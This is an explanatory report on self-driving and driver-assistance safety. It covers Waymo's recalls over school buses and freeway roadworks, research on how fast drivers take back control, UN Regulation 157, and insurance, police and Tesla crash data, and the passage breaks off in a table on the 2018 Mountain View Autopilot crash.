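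In January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during drop-off hours. Waymo reported minor injuries. When NHTSA opened its investigation, it had not attributed the collision to any part of the software. It set out to examine whether the car had been cautious enough before the collision, given the young pedestrians nearby, whether it had kept to the speed limit, and how it behaved after the impact.

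Speed matters near a school at drop-off time because a car may have very little room to stop. Suppose a child steps out 10 metres ahead of a car that takes half a second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. At 15 mph the car stops in about 6.6 metres. At 25 mph it hits the child at about 18 mph. These speeds are illustrative, not those of the Waymo car. Even an attentive driver may be unable to avoid a child who appears suddenly, but most would know to slow down near a school at that time. If NHTSA finds that the car was going too fast for the setting, the failure will lie in its planning or in the requirements for school zones, even if it detected the child instantly.

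### School buses in Austin and Atlanta

Every American state requires drivers to stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm, a folding stop sign, is extended. In September 2025 an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo car driving around a bus. Waymo said the car had approached from an angle where the lights and sign were not visible, according to ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?*.

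Most of the reported cases of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses came from Austin. CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software* reports that by 5 December the Austin school district had counted 20 cases and Atlanta's had counted six. In one Austin case, the car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road, according to a letter from the district quoted in NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). Texas authorities asked Waymo to suspend service in school districts, but the company declined because it believed its latest fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

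Waymo described a different fault in its filing for the recall, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. The feature had caused no known problem with school buses until Waymo changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. The new version reached most of the fleet in mid-September. Some cars then stopped correctly for a school bus, calculated that they were holding it up, and moved off while its lights were still flashing.

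A wrong prediction triggered the fault, but the planning rules made it dangerous because they gave moving out of the way priority over staying stopped for children. Waymo said the cars could still detect and avoid pedestrians while passing a bus, and that it knew of no collisions.

An attentive driver would easily understand what a stopped school bus means, but many drivers pass one anyway, usually because they are impatient or not paying attention. Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses because they followed an instruction that was sensible in other situations. Before deciding on a recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass stopped school buses.

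### Faults shared by a whole fleet

Cars with the same software share its faults, so even a rare fault adds up across a fleet. If a software release gives each car a probability *p* of driving on at a stopped bus, and the fleet meets *K* stopped buses a week, the expected number of violations is

violations per week = *K* × *p*

In a fleet that met 10,000 buses a week, a fault that appears once in 1,000 encounters would cause ten violations a week, though a single car might never show it. NPR reports that NHTSA used similar reasoning. Because Waymo's cars were driving about 2 million miles a week, the regulator judged that there had very likely been other incidents before the one shown on television.

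A shared fault can also be quicker to correct. An ordinary carmaker has to persuade thousands of owners to bring in their cars or accept an update. Waymo owns its whole fleet, and it installed new software on all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. That was eight weeks after the first violation it later traced to the fault. The update made the cars give priority to staying still for the bus. Every car already had the new software when Waymo filed the recall on 10 December, so none had to leave service. Such a recall mainly creates a public record of the fault and lets the regulator check the remedy.

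Updates can also introduce faults, as Waymo's did in September. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, told Zipper that companies should "reset the odometer" for their safety data after a major update. Waymo's director of safety research replied that each update goes through rigorous testing and a readiness review.

Waymo linked 12 police citations to the school bus fault, while the two districts had counted 26 incidents. Some incidents may not have led to a citation, and others may have had a different cause that this update would not necessarily fix.

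### School buses after the fix

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody aboard stopped in daylight for a school bus on an Austin street with no central divider. It sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives this preliminary account and does not assign a probable cause.

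The Waymo car acted correctly until a worker gave it the wrong answer. That was the immediate error, but the software may also have needed a rule for handling answers that conflict with what the cameras show. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, four of them before the Waymo car did, so it would be hard to argue that the car behaved worse than the traffic around it. However, Waymo had promised that its software would not repeat people's bad driving habits.

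In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 Waymo vehicles to investigate whether a recall had worked. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the regulator as saying that most of the incidents came after the remedy date. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

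The fix may have reduced violations even if most of the incidents came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the update was complete, and the query came about 51 weeks later. If violations had continued at the same weekly rate, about 85% would have come after the fix. If only just over half did, the rate fell by about 80%, or somewhat less once school holidays are left out. A growing fleet would have met more buses, so the drop per encounter would be larger. Closer attention from schools and police could also have raised the number of reports after the fix.

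Waymo's reply is also open to doubt. The period since March includes the summer holidays, and a car can pass a stopped bus without getting a citation, as happened in the first violation that Waymo traced to the fault. To judge the remedy, NHTSA needs to know how many stopped buses the cars met and how many they passed, both before and after it.

The case is a test of the promise that one update can correct a mistake everywhere. The update may well have removed the fault that Waymo described. But an update removes only the causes that engineers have found, and a car may pass a school bus for several reasons, including a blocked view, a wrong prediction or a wrong answer from a person.

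### Closed roadworks on freeways

Waymo's trouble with roadworks is a clearer example of cars failing in the same way. On 11 April 2026 a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past signs for a closed freeway ramp and into planned roadworks, and five more cases followed on 19 April, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). On 18 May seven cars drove between the cones of a lane closure in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo restricted its freeway service that month and decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 vehicles.

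According to Waymo's filing, as quoted by The Washington Times (2026), the cars might enter roadworks at speed because they gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the closure, or both. The first is a planning fault and the second a perception fault. Freeway closures have signs and cones so that drivers can understand them at speed, and an attentive person would normally do so easily.

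A shared fault would tend to produce these clusters. Suppose each car has a 1 in 1,000 chance of misreading a particular road closure. If the errors were independent, the chance of three cars in a row misreading it would be 1 in a billion. But cars with the same software and nearly the same view don't make independent errors, so if the first one drives in, the next probably will too. A fleet with a good average record can therefore send several cars into the same group of road workers in one night.

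Waymo began installing a software remedy on 16 June, according to a copy of the recall notice, *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026). Quartz (2026) reports that the remedy also included new operating procedures. Freeway service resumed in July and covered a larger part of California from August, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026).

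On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, a manoeuvre known as a traffic break. A human driver would understand from the police cars' behaviour not to overtake. It is unclear from the reports whether the Waymo car failed to recognise them or recognised them and planned the wrong response.

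The California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways on 11 November. A department spokesman called their freeway operation an "imminent hazard" to public safety because the cars kept entering places where people were working, according to KPBS's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Waymo said that the US 101 incidents involved no injuries or collisions. It also suspended driverless freeway trips in its other markets but kept carrying passengers on surface streets.

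Waymo's published comparisons with human drivers cover only surface streets, so the department's decision doesn't depend on them. Nobody has published how many closures the cars handled correctly, so the incidents don't show whether the June update made entries into roadworks rarer. But a known fault had apparently returned after a remedy, in places where a car at freeway speed could kill several workers, and a regulator could reasonably act before there were enough crashes to calculate a rate.

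The restriction also puts the burden of proof on Waymo. Under the school bus recall, Waymo chose the remedy, tested it and installed it while the cars stayed in service, and the regulator questioned the result a year later. In California, Waymo must show that its cars can detect roadworks and emergency vehicles and respond correctly before the restriction is lifted, as CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports. This process is slower, but it doesn't expose road workers to an update that hasn't been shown to work.

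A company can also narrow the conditions in which its cars drive while it looks for a fix. Waymo did this after finding that its cars might slow down for standing water on faster roads and then drive into it. According to NHTSA (2026), all the affected cars had tighter weather limits and new maps by 20 April 2026, but the permanent remedy was still in development. These limits depend on knowing where the water will be. In May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets. On freeways, it has gone back to putting trained specialists behind the wheel as it continues its tests.

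## Experiments on people taking back control

Waymo has put specialists back behind the wheel on freeways, relying on them to watch a machine drive and step in when it makes a mistake. Psychologists have long doubted that people can do this well. Lisanne Bainbridge of University College London set out the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper about industrial plants and aircraft. She argued that designers automate what they can and leave people the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. The operator must then watch the machine and take over when it fails. A takeover usually demands more skill than ordinary operation, because something has already gone wrong, but the operator has less practice and knows less about what is happening.

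A driver who has to take over a car on a motorway has a few seconds to work out what is happening, whereas Bainbridge notes that people who ran a plant by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process.

### Four ways that supervision fails

Vigilance decrement is the decline in people's ability to notice rare events the longer they watch for them. Bainbridge cites experiments from 1950 which suggest that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on something where very little happens. If this applies to driving, people supervising a self-driving car will miss more of its mistakes late in a long trip than at the start, however hard they try.

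Automation complacency means checking a machine less because it has worked well so far. It depends on the machine's record rather than the length of the trip, so drivers are likely to supervise the software less well as it improves. Requiring people to prove they are watching by doing a task may not help. Bainbridge points out that operators who have to keep a log can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

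Loss of skill affects how people respond once they notice a problem. A practised plant operator makes a few well-timed adjustments, while someone out of practice overshoots and has to correct. Similarly, an out-of-practice driver might respond promptly but swerve. If a car needs its driver's help once every 1,000 km and he travels 10,000 km a year, he gets to practise taking over ten times a year. Making the system ten times as reliable would reduce that to once. Driving by hand on other roads maintains his ordinary skills but doesn't prepare him for a sudden takeover. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

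Mode confusion means being wrong about what a machine is currently doing. *Transition to Manual* (Eriksson, Banks and Stanton, 2017), an experiment on British motorways, used a Tesla in which this could easily happen. Pressing the brake switched off both the automatic steering and the cruise control, but turning the wheel switched off only the steering. A driver who grabbed the wheel might think he had full control while the cruise control was still setting his speed. Even alert and skilful drivers can make this mistake.

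These problems need different remedies, because more practice won't help a driver who hasn't noticed anything wrong, and a louder alarm won't help one who steers badly.

Bainbridge based her argument on earlier research, none of it about self-driving cars. Drivers have more to look at than people watching a row of dials, so the half-hour limit may not apply exactly to driving. But a supervising driver has to catch the car's own mistakes, which can be very rare even in busy traffic. Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012) revisited her argument in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, looking for the same ironies in three fields that depend on complex technology.

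### How a takeover experiment works

Most experiments on drivers use a simulator and follow roughly the same steps:

1. The participant practises, then switches on the automation and lets the simulated car drive.
2. He does a secondary task, such as reading, watching a film or playing a game on a tablet.
3. The car issues a takeover request with a sound, a light, a vibration or some combination of these.
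4. A hazard lies ahead, often a crashed or stationary car in the same lane. The time until the car would reach it is the time budget.
5. The computer records the takeover time, which runs from the request to the driver's first deliberate action. A common threshold is turning the wheel by 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal 10% of the way.
6. Some researchers also measure how well the driver handles the car afterwards, for example how hard he brakes and how close he comes to the obstacle.

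The driver can't use the whole time budget for reacting, because he also needs time to avoid the hazard. If he brakes to a stop, the longest safe takeover time is

time budget − speed ÷ (2 × braking rate)

At 130 km/h (36.1 metres per second), a driver who is alerted 7 seconds before reaching an obstacle must start braking within 4.4 seconds to stop in time, assuming the car slows at 7 metres per second squared. A driver who took 5 seconds would hit the obstacle at about 62 km/h. With only 3 seconds' warning, the driver would have to brake within 0.4 seconds, which is hardly possible.

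### How long drivers take to respond

The largest collection of results is Zhang, de Winter and colleagues' *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019), which combines 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies reported 520 average takeover times, one for each experimental condition. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. The standard deviation measures variation between conditions, not between individual drivers.

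Drivers take longer when they have longer. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, reviewed 25 earlier studies and found this pattern for the most common time budgets:

| Time budget | Mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 1.14 seconds |
| 4 seconds | 2.05 seconds |
| 6 seconds | 2.69 seconds |
| 7 seconds | 3.04 seconds |

The longest average in the meta-analysis came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown. Zhang and colleagues explain the pattern by distinguishing how fast drivers can respond from how fast they want to. Drivers with time to spare check the mirrors and adjust their position first. An average of 2.72 seconds therefore depends as much on how the experiments were designed as on the people in them.

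They also used a statistical model to estimate the effect of each condition separately. The baseline is an urgent takeover at Level 3 or above with an audible request. In the baseline, the driver is doing a visual task with nothing in his hands, and no other road users affect his response. Each row changes one condition from the baseline.

| Condition | Estimated mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.15 seconds |
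| Level 2 instead of Level 3 or above | 1.62 seconds |
| Vibration as well as sound | 1.80 seconds |
| No visual task | 1.95 seconds |
| Other road users to take into account | 2.58 seconds |
| No sound | 2.66 seconds |
| Holding a device | 2.71 seconds |
| Low urgency | 3.43 seconds |

Age had no clear effect, perhaps because older drivers compensate for slower reactions by taking over as soon as they can or by getting less absorbed in the secondary task.

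Even Level 2 drivers, who are supposed to be watching, respond more slowly than people driving by hand. Eriksson and colleagues put the response time to a sudden event at about 1 second for someone driving by hand, and 1.1 to 1.5 seconds longer for someone whose driver assistance fails. At 130 km/h, a car travels another 40 to 54 metres in that extra time.

The averages in the meta-analysis probably overstate how well drivers would take over in ordinary use. Participants know they are in an experiment and expect something to happen. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people took part in several conditions, and where researchers compared a first takeover with a second, the second was about 1 second faster. The averages also leave out the participants who never responded.

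Crashes depend on the drivers who are slowest to respond, including any who have fallen asleep. Even if all 4,556 participants had responded, as many as one driver in 1,500 might still fail to respond, according to the formula for fleets without a death. Zhang and colleagues say their results can't show how much warning is safe, because a crash may come from a response as rare as one in 100,000.

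Eriksson and Stanton's own experiment shows the spread better. They had 26 people drive a simulated motorway at 70 mph and asked them to take back control about a dozen times per drive. No hazard was coming, and drivers were told to take over only when they felt it was safe. The median time to take over was 4.56 seconds when they were watching the road and 6.06 seconds when they were reading. With drivers watching the road, the middle half of the times spanned only 1.63 seconds, but the slowest was 25.75 seconds.

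### Checks on real roads

People in a simulator know they can't get hurt, which might make them slower than drivers on a real road. Only five of the 129 studies in the meta-analysis used a real car. To check the simulator results, Eriksson and colleagues put 12 people in a Tesla Model S on the M40 and M42 motorways, with a safety driver in the passenger seat, and gave them the same kind of request.

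| Takeover time | Simulator, 26 drivers | Motorway, 12 drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest | 1.97 seconds | 1.21 seconds |
| Median | 4.56 seconds | 3.08 seconds |
| Slowest | 25.75 seconds | 15.41 seconds |

Drivers took back control about 1.5 seconds faster on the motorway than in the simulator. Real danger may be one reason, but there were others. The motorway drivers had taken extra driver training and had used driver assistance before, though not Tesla's. They could take over with the pedals, the wheel or a stalk beside it, while those in the simulator had to find a button on a touchscreen.

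Eriksson and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.97 between the two sets of times and argue that it supports the use of simulators. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they sorted each set from fastest to slowest before comparing them, and two sorted lists always rise together. The correlation shows that the two distributions have a similar shape, but not that a driver who is slow in the simulator will be slow on the road. Different people took part in the two tests, so the data couldn't show this even without the sorting.

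The motorway test also left out the conditions that worry Bainbridge most. Drivers were asked to take control or hand it over every 30 to 45 seconds, so nobody had time to become bored or complacent, and the researchers had reminded them that they were responsible for the car. The slowest response still took 15 seconds, which suggests that some drivers would take longer after an hour without a request.

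Professional test drivers can respond much faster. Eriksson and colleagues cite Google's 2015 report that, across 272 failures of its prototypes on public roads, its drivers took 0.84 seconds on average to respond. But test drivers aren't always attentive, as the operator in Uber's fatal crash in Tempe showed.

### From the first action to stable control

A short takeover time can be a sign of danger. Takeover time ends when the driver first steers or brakes, and that action may be a bad one. Zhang and colleagues note that in several experiments, drivers who had little time or a lot to think about responded quickly but dangerously, braking or steering violently.

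Schwarz, in a paper on takeover requests, cites data suggesting that drivers of highly automated cars may need about 15 seconds to take back control, and that it can take 40 seconds before the car is completely stable. At 130 km/h, a car covers 542 metres in 15 seconds and 1.4 km in 40. *Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and Lai, 2014) reports a similar time for taking back control. In its experiment, a simulator switched off the automation either at regular intervals or after the driver had looked away for a certain time. Without advance warning, drivers took 10 to 15 seconds to resume control.

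Longer notice seems to help. In a simulator test with 16 people, those who had 50 seconds' notice instead of 5 controlled their speed and distance better over the next minute and were more aware of the traffic. Unexpectedly, people who had not been playing a game steered worse in the first ten seconds than people who had, but this could easily be chance in such a small group.

In the systematic review *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang (2025) credits Zhang and colleagues with finding that longer time budgets lead to both longer takeover times and better performance. But Zhang and colleagues' meta-analysis measured only takeover time, and they cite an earlier review of 11 studies for the finding about performance. Until more researchers publish measures of driving quality, there will be much less evidence that extra time makes takeovers safer than that drivers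 use it.

### Ten seconds at motorway speed

The international rules for Level 3 cars give drivers at least ten seconds to take back control in most cases. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between opposing traffic. The regulation has been in force since January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations (2020). The original version allowed speeds up to 60 km/h. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) records the amendment that raised the limit to 130 km/h and added lane changes.

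The car keeps driving after a takeover request and must make the alert more insistent within 4 seconds. If the driver still hasn't taken over, the car begins an automatic stop, called a minimum risk manoeuvre, no earlier than 10 seconds after the request.

At 130 km/h, a car travels 108 metres in 3 seconds and 361 metres in 10.

| | Time | Distance at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Mean in the meta-analysis | 2.72 seconds | 98 metres |
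| Median for drivers who were reading | 6.06 seconds | 219 metres |
| Earliest start of a routine automatic stop | 10 seconds | 361 metres |
| Slowest response on the motorway | 15.41 seconds | 556 metres |
| Slowest response in the simulator | 25.75 seconds | 930 metres |

Ten seconds is more than enough time for an average driver to take back control. One earlier review concluded that a fully distracted driver needs at least 7 seconds, and another concluded that 10 seconds is adequate. But both of the slowest drivers in the table would have needed more than 10 seconds.

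Under the regulation, the car should brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared during the stop. Stopping from 130 km/h at that rate takes 9 seconds and 163 metres. If the car doesn't slow down before the stop begins, it travels 524 metres from the request to a standstill. For a planned event, such as the driver's motorway exit, the car has to make the request early enough to stop before it gets there.

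The driver who took 15.41 seconds would have regained control after the car had slowed to about 52 km/h, on a road where other vehicles might be travelling at 130 km/h. The driver who took 25.75 seconds would have found the car stationary. Neither was under any pressure to respond, so a more insistent alert might have made both respond sooner. A car that can change lanes by itself may stop on the hard shoulder, but one that cannot may have to stop in its own lane.

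Ten seconds' warning isn't always possible. At 130 km/h, a car with a sensor range of 250 metres would reach an object at the edge of that range in about 7 seconds. The regulation therefore requires the car to brake or swerve by itself if a collision is imminent. After a severe failure, the car may begin the automatic stop at once instead of waiting ten seconds.

This makes the Level 3 system very different from the automation in many experiments, in which the car would hit the obstacle if the driver did nothing. Those experiments are a better guide to Level 2, where the driver is the fallback from the start.

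In June 2026 a UN forum adopted a broader regulation for automated driving systems. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) describes it as the first global rules for fully autonomous driving. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) notes late changes to the regulation's fallback requirements. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, an international federation of motoring clubs, says it wants the role of the "fallback user" to be clear and the same everywhere. It also warns regulators not to underestimate the demands on people who supervise these systems.

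### Train drivers and automatic operation

A driver at GoA2, who watches the track while automatic train operation (ATO) drives the train, has much the same job as Bainbridge's plant operator. Bainbridge's half-hour limit on sustained attention may apply better here than on the road, because hardly anything happens in a metro tunnel.

Takeovers are less urgent on Metrorail, where a train that loses its speed commands stops, and the operator takes over at low speed after speaking to a controller. Bainbridge recommends this approach wherever shutting down is simple and cheap. Reaction time then matters less than skill and knowledge of the route, which the operators in Metrorail's red signal overruns sometimes lacked.

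Obstacles on the track are an exception, because automatic train protection (ATP) doesn't detect them and the driver may have only seconds to brake. A simulator experiment could test whether automatic train operation (ATO) makes drivers slower to notice obstacles. The reaction times that Tagiew and Balaji published don't show this either way, because their drivers were waiting for obstacles to appear.

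A realistic test would take a lot of simulator time. Suppose drivers miss 5% of obstacles when driving by hand and 10% under ATO, and each meets one obstacle in a three-hour session. Researchers would need about 340 sessions of each kind, or roughly 2,000 hours in total, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at 95% confidence. They can save time by showing obstacles more often, but drivers then expect them and stay more alert than they would at work. Experiments on car drivers have the same problem.

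### Testing the remedies

Researchers have measured how several remedies change takeover time. Most of the figures are averages of direct comparisons in the meta-analysis. Autonomous Vehicle International, a trade magazine, reports the test of gradual handback.

| Remedy | Change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Sound or vibration instead of a light alone | 1.41 seconds faster |
| Having taken over once before | 1.00 second faster |
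| A takeover request instead of none | 0.58 seconds faster |
| Being able to anticipate the request | 0.54 seconds faster |
| Gradual handback of steering | No difference |
| Longer time budget | 1.35 seconds slower |

The results for sound, vibration and anticipation come from five or fewer studies each. More elaborate alerts added little. Takeover requests that indicated where the hazard was didn't make drivers take control faster, though they might still help drivers choose the right response.

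Practice has a large effect, but the experiments measured it within the same session or in a second one, so they don't show whether it lasts until a takeover months later. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or training them on a simulator if that wasn't practical. She warned that a simulator can't reproduce faults nobody has thought of, so training should teach general strategies rather than specific responses.

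Putting down a phone or tablet may be the simplest improvement. In direct comparisons, holding a device added 1.33 seconds to takeover time, during which a car at 130 km/h travels 48 metres. Zhang and colleagues recommend that drivers not use handheld devices if a takeover could be urgent, and suggest a mounted screen instead. UN Regulation 157 requires the car's own screens to stop showing films or games as soon as the car issues a takeover request, but this doesn't affect a phone or book in the driver's hands.

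A test of gradual handback shows why takeover time is a poor measure on its own. Thirty drivers had to change lanes at 100 km/h to avoid a stationary vehicle. In some takeovers the car returned control all at once, and in others it kept guiding the steering through forces on the wheel. With the guidance, drivers swerved less and kept further behind the obstacle, although they passed closer to its side. Takeover times did not differ, so a study that measured only time would have found no benefit.

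Driver monitoring is meant to detect drivers who can no longer respond. Under UN Regulation 157, the car must have detected at least two signs in the previous 30 seconds that the driver is available, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement. If it hasn't, it warns the driver and, within 15 seconds, issues a takeover request. A driver who fell asleep just after the last sign could go 55 seconds before the car was allowed to begin a routine stop. At 130 km/h, the car would travel almost 2 km in that time. This delay is tolerable only because the car can still drive itself. The signs can't show whether an awake driver has been following the traffic.

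For drivers who never respond, only an automatic stop will help. Bainbridge argued that if a process can fail within seconds, the response must be automatic, and that if this is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the process should not be built. In line with the first part of that argument, UN Regulation 157 requires the car to handle emergencies itself. At Level 2, a driver who responds two seconds late may have no such protection.

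## Accidents while drivers supervise automation

Experiments can show how quickly drivers respond to a takeover request, but not whether people who own a Level 2 car crash less than they would without the automation. Partial automation could prevent crashes by keeping the car in its lane and well back from the vehicle in front, but it could also cause them by encouraging drivers to stop watching the road. More than half of the new models on sale in America in 2023 offered such a system, so insurers and police forces now have years of records.

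### Insurance claims and police reports

The Highway Loss Data Institute, IIHS's sister organisation, compared insurance claims for cars of the same models with and without particular features. The comparison covered Nissan Rogues from 2017 to 2019 and BMWs and Minis from 2013 to 2017 (IIHS, 2024). Claims for damage to other people's property were 8% lower for Nissans and 13% lower for BMWs with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Nissan's ProPILOT Assist and BMW's Driving Assistant Plus, which steer and control speed, brought no further significant reduction.

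BMWs that also had adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle in front, had 25% fewer of these claims. Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, found that better emergency braking could explain the extra reduction. Emergency braking on those cars used a camera as well as radar, and on some models it worked at all speeds instead of only up to 35 mph.

Insurance claims include many bumps in car parks and on side streets, where drivers seldom use partial automation. Cicchino therefore used police reports from 17 states. She counted only crashes in which the car ran into the vehicle in front or drifted out of its lane, because the systems might prevent these. The table compares cars that had partial automation with cars that had only the matching crash-avoidance feature. A ratio below 1 means fewer crashes per mile with partial automation, and the brackets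 give 95% confidence intervals.

| | Motorways and similar roads | Roads with limits of 35 mph or less |
|---|---|---|
| Nissan, rear-end crashes | 0.74 (0.55 to 1.00) | 0.57 (0.41 to 0.80) |
| Nissan, lane departures | 0.75 (0.56 to 1.00) | 0.69 (0.51 to 0.93) |
| BMW, lane departures | 0.89 (0.68 to 1.17) | No significant difference |

Nissans with the system appeared to have about a quarter fewer accidents on motorways. The reduction was at least as large on slow roads, where drivers hardly use the system and its steering works only behind another vehicle, so something else about these cars or their owners must explain at least part of the difference.

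Better headlights are one possible explanation for the advantage of Rogues with ProPILOT Assist in lane-departure crashes. These cars were more likely to have the better of two headlight packages, and their advantage was largest in the dark, at 43%. Other IIHS research found that headlights of that standard reduce single-vehicle crashes at night by about 15%, so they probably explain only part of the advantage. People who pay extra for driver assistance may also drive more carefully.

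How often drivers switch the system on limits what it can do. If it is on for a fraction *u* of the driving and prevents a fraction *e* of the crashes during that time, the ratio is

1 − *u* × *e*

Volvo drivers in an earlier trial used their car's system for an average of 8% to 20% of their motorway miles. At 20%, even a system that prevented every crash while it was on could lower the ratio only to 0.80. A system that prevented half of those crashes would lower it to 0.90, and an effect that small could easily go undetected in Cicchino's data.

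The studies may also have missed a benefit, because their mileage data don't separate motorways from other roads. Suppose owners with ProPILOT Assist did 40% of their driving on motorways and other owners did 30%. The motorway ratio for rear-end crashes would then be 0.56 instead of 0.74, and the ratio on other roads would rise from 0.57 to 0.67. The studies therefore provide no good evidence of a benefit but don't rule one out. They also covered early systems that both companies have since replaced.

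Even a very good automated system for motorway driving would have a modest effect on total crashes, because only 6% of police-reported crashes in America in 2021 were rear-end crashes or unintentional lane departures on interstate highways. The evidence for automatic emergency braking is much stronger. In Cicchino's study, Nissans with it had 49% fewer rear-end crashes on motorways than Nissans without it.

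### Tesla's published figures

Tesla claims a far larger safety benefit for its own systems. For the third quarter of 2025, it reported one crash per 6.36 million miles driven with Autopilot, its motorway assistance system. It reported one per 993,000 miles for Teslas driven without Autopilot, and put the American average at one per 702,000. In late 2025 it also began publishing figures for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which also steers on city streets. It reported one major collision per 5.1 million miles with FSD, compared with about one per 699,000 for the average driver.

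The company argues that a human driver is safer with a computer that monitors the road constantly, and that the human can correct, than driving alone. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe the driver's new job as active supervision, which requires understanding what the car is doing and being ready to take control instantly. Some driving data support the company's argument. Cicchino cites a study of Cadillac drivers, who braked hard less often with General Motors' Super Cruise on than when driving by hand in similar conditions.

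Tesla's figures can't establish how large the benefit is, because Autopilot does most of its driving on motorways. In 2021 American interstates carried 26% of all miles but had only 10% of crashes. The crash rate on them, relative to other roads, was

(0.10 ÷ 0.26) ÷ (0.90 ÷ 0.74) ≈ 0.32

A system that had no effect on crashes would therefore appear to reduce them by 68% compared with driving elsewhere if people used it only on interstates. Cicchino cites a 2024 study by Noah Goodall that adjusted Tesla's figures for the amount of motorway driving and found that crash rates with and without Autopilot were closer than Tesla had reported.

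The comparison with the average driver also depends on what counts as a crash. Tesla counts Autopilot crashes in which an airbag or another restraint deployed. According to NHTSA, airbags deploy in 18% of police-reported crashes. If the national average includes the other 82%, Tesla's record could look up to 5.6 times better than it would under the same definition. Driving only on interstates would make it look another 2.6 times better than the average for all roads. Together, these two differences could make Tesla's record look about 14 times better, which is more than the ninefold advantage that Tesla reports.

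That doesn't show that Autopilot is more dangerous than ordinary driving. Seat-belt tensioners can fire without an airbag, so the true adjustment for definitions is smaller. Other differences favour Tesla. Its cars are newer than the average American car and have emergency braking as standard, and its owners may be safer drivers than average. Drivers can also switch Autopilot off before a difficult stretch of road, so it drives the easier miles.

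Tesla counts a crash if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before impact, so a crash still counts if the driver takes over at the last moment. But some drivers need much longer than five seconds to regain stable control. NHTSA uses a 15-second window in its current inquiry into FSD.

The objection about motorways applies less to FSD's figures, because people use it in cities. The figures still measure the software and its supervisor together. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode since July 2024. A fair comparison would also need the mileage on each type of road.

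### Attention on real roads

IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes two studies with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, each a month long. In one, 29 volunteers drove a Volvo with partial automation. They ate, groomed themselves and used electronic devices more often with the system on than when driving by hand. The group with the newest software was distracted for more than 30% of the time they used it.

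In the other study, 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a Tesla for a month. At the time, Autopilot monitored attention only by measuring turning force on the steering wheel. It gave 3,858 warnings over about 12,000 miles, or roughly one every three miles. In about half of them, the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but wasn't moving it enough.

Between the first week and the fourth, initial reminders became 26% more frequent per mile, while warnings that escalated because the driver hadn't responded fell by 64%. Drivers looked away and took both hands off the wheel more often around the time of the alerts. They had learned to silence a reminder with a nudge and then return to what they were doing, so the drop in escalated warnings did not mean that they had become more attentive.

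Many owners also misjudge what their car can do. *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving*, an IIHS survey of about 600 regular users, found that 53% of Super Cruise users and 42% of Autopilot users were comfortable treating their car as self-driving, compared with 12% of ProPILOT Assist users. These differences may reflect marketing and design, or the kind of person who buys each car.

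There is less evidence on how drivers handle minor failures. Xiang, Zhang and Yan (2025), in *Exploring Micro Accidents and Driver Responses in Automated Driving*, collected 277 online clips of events such as sudden braking and poor lane changes. Two-thirds of the people who watched the clips failed to recognise the danger beforehand, though the paper calls these viewers drivers. It also classifies Teslas as Level 3. People upload unusual moments, so the clips can't show how often such failures happen.

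### Mountain View, 2018

On 23 March 2018 a Tesla Model X on Autopilot was travelling south on US 101 in Mountain View, California. It steered into the paved triangle between the motorway and a left-hand exit, and hit the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 mph. The driver, an Apple engineer, died. The NTSB reconstructed the last part of the journey from the car's records in its 2020 report.

| Time before impact | Event |
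|---|---|
| Nearly 19 minutes | The driver switches on Autopilot for the last time |
| More than 15 minutes | The last warning to put his hands on the wheel |
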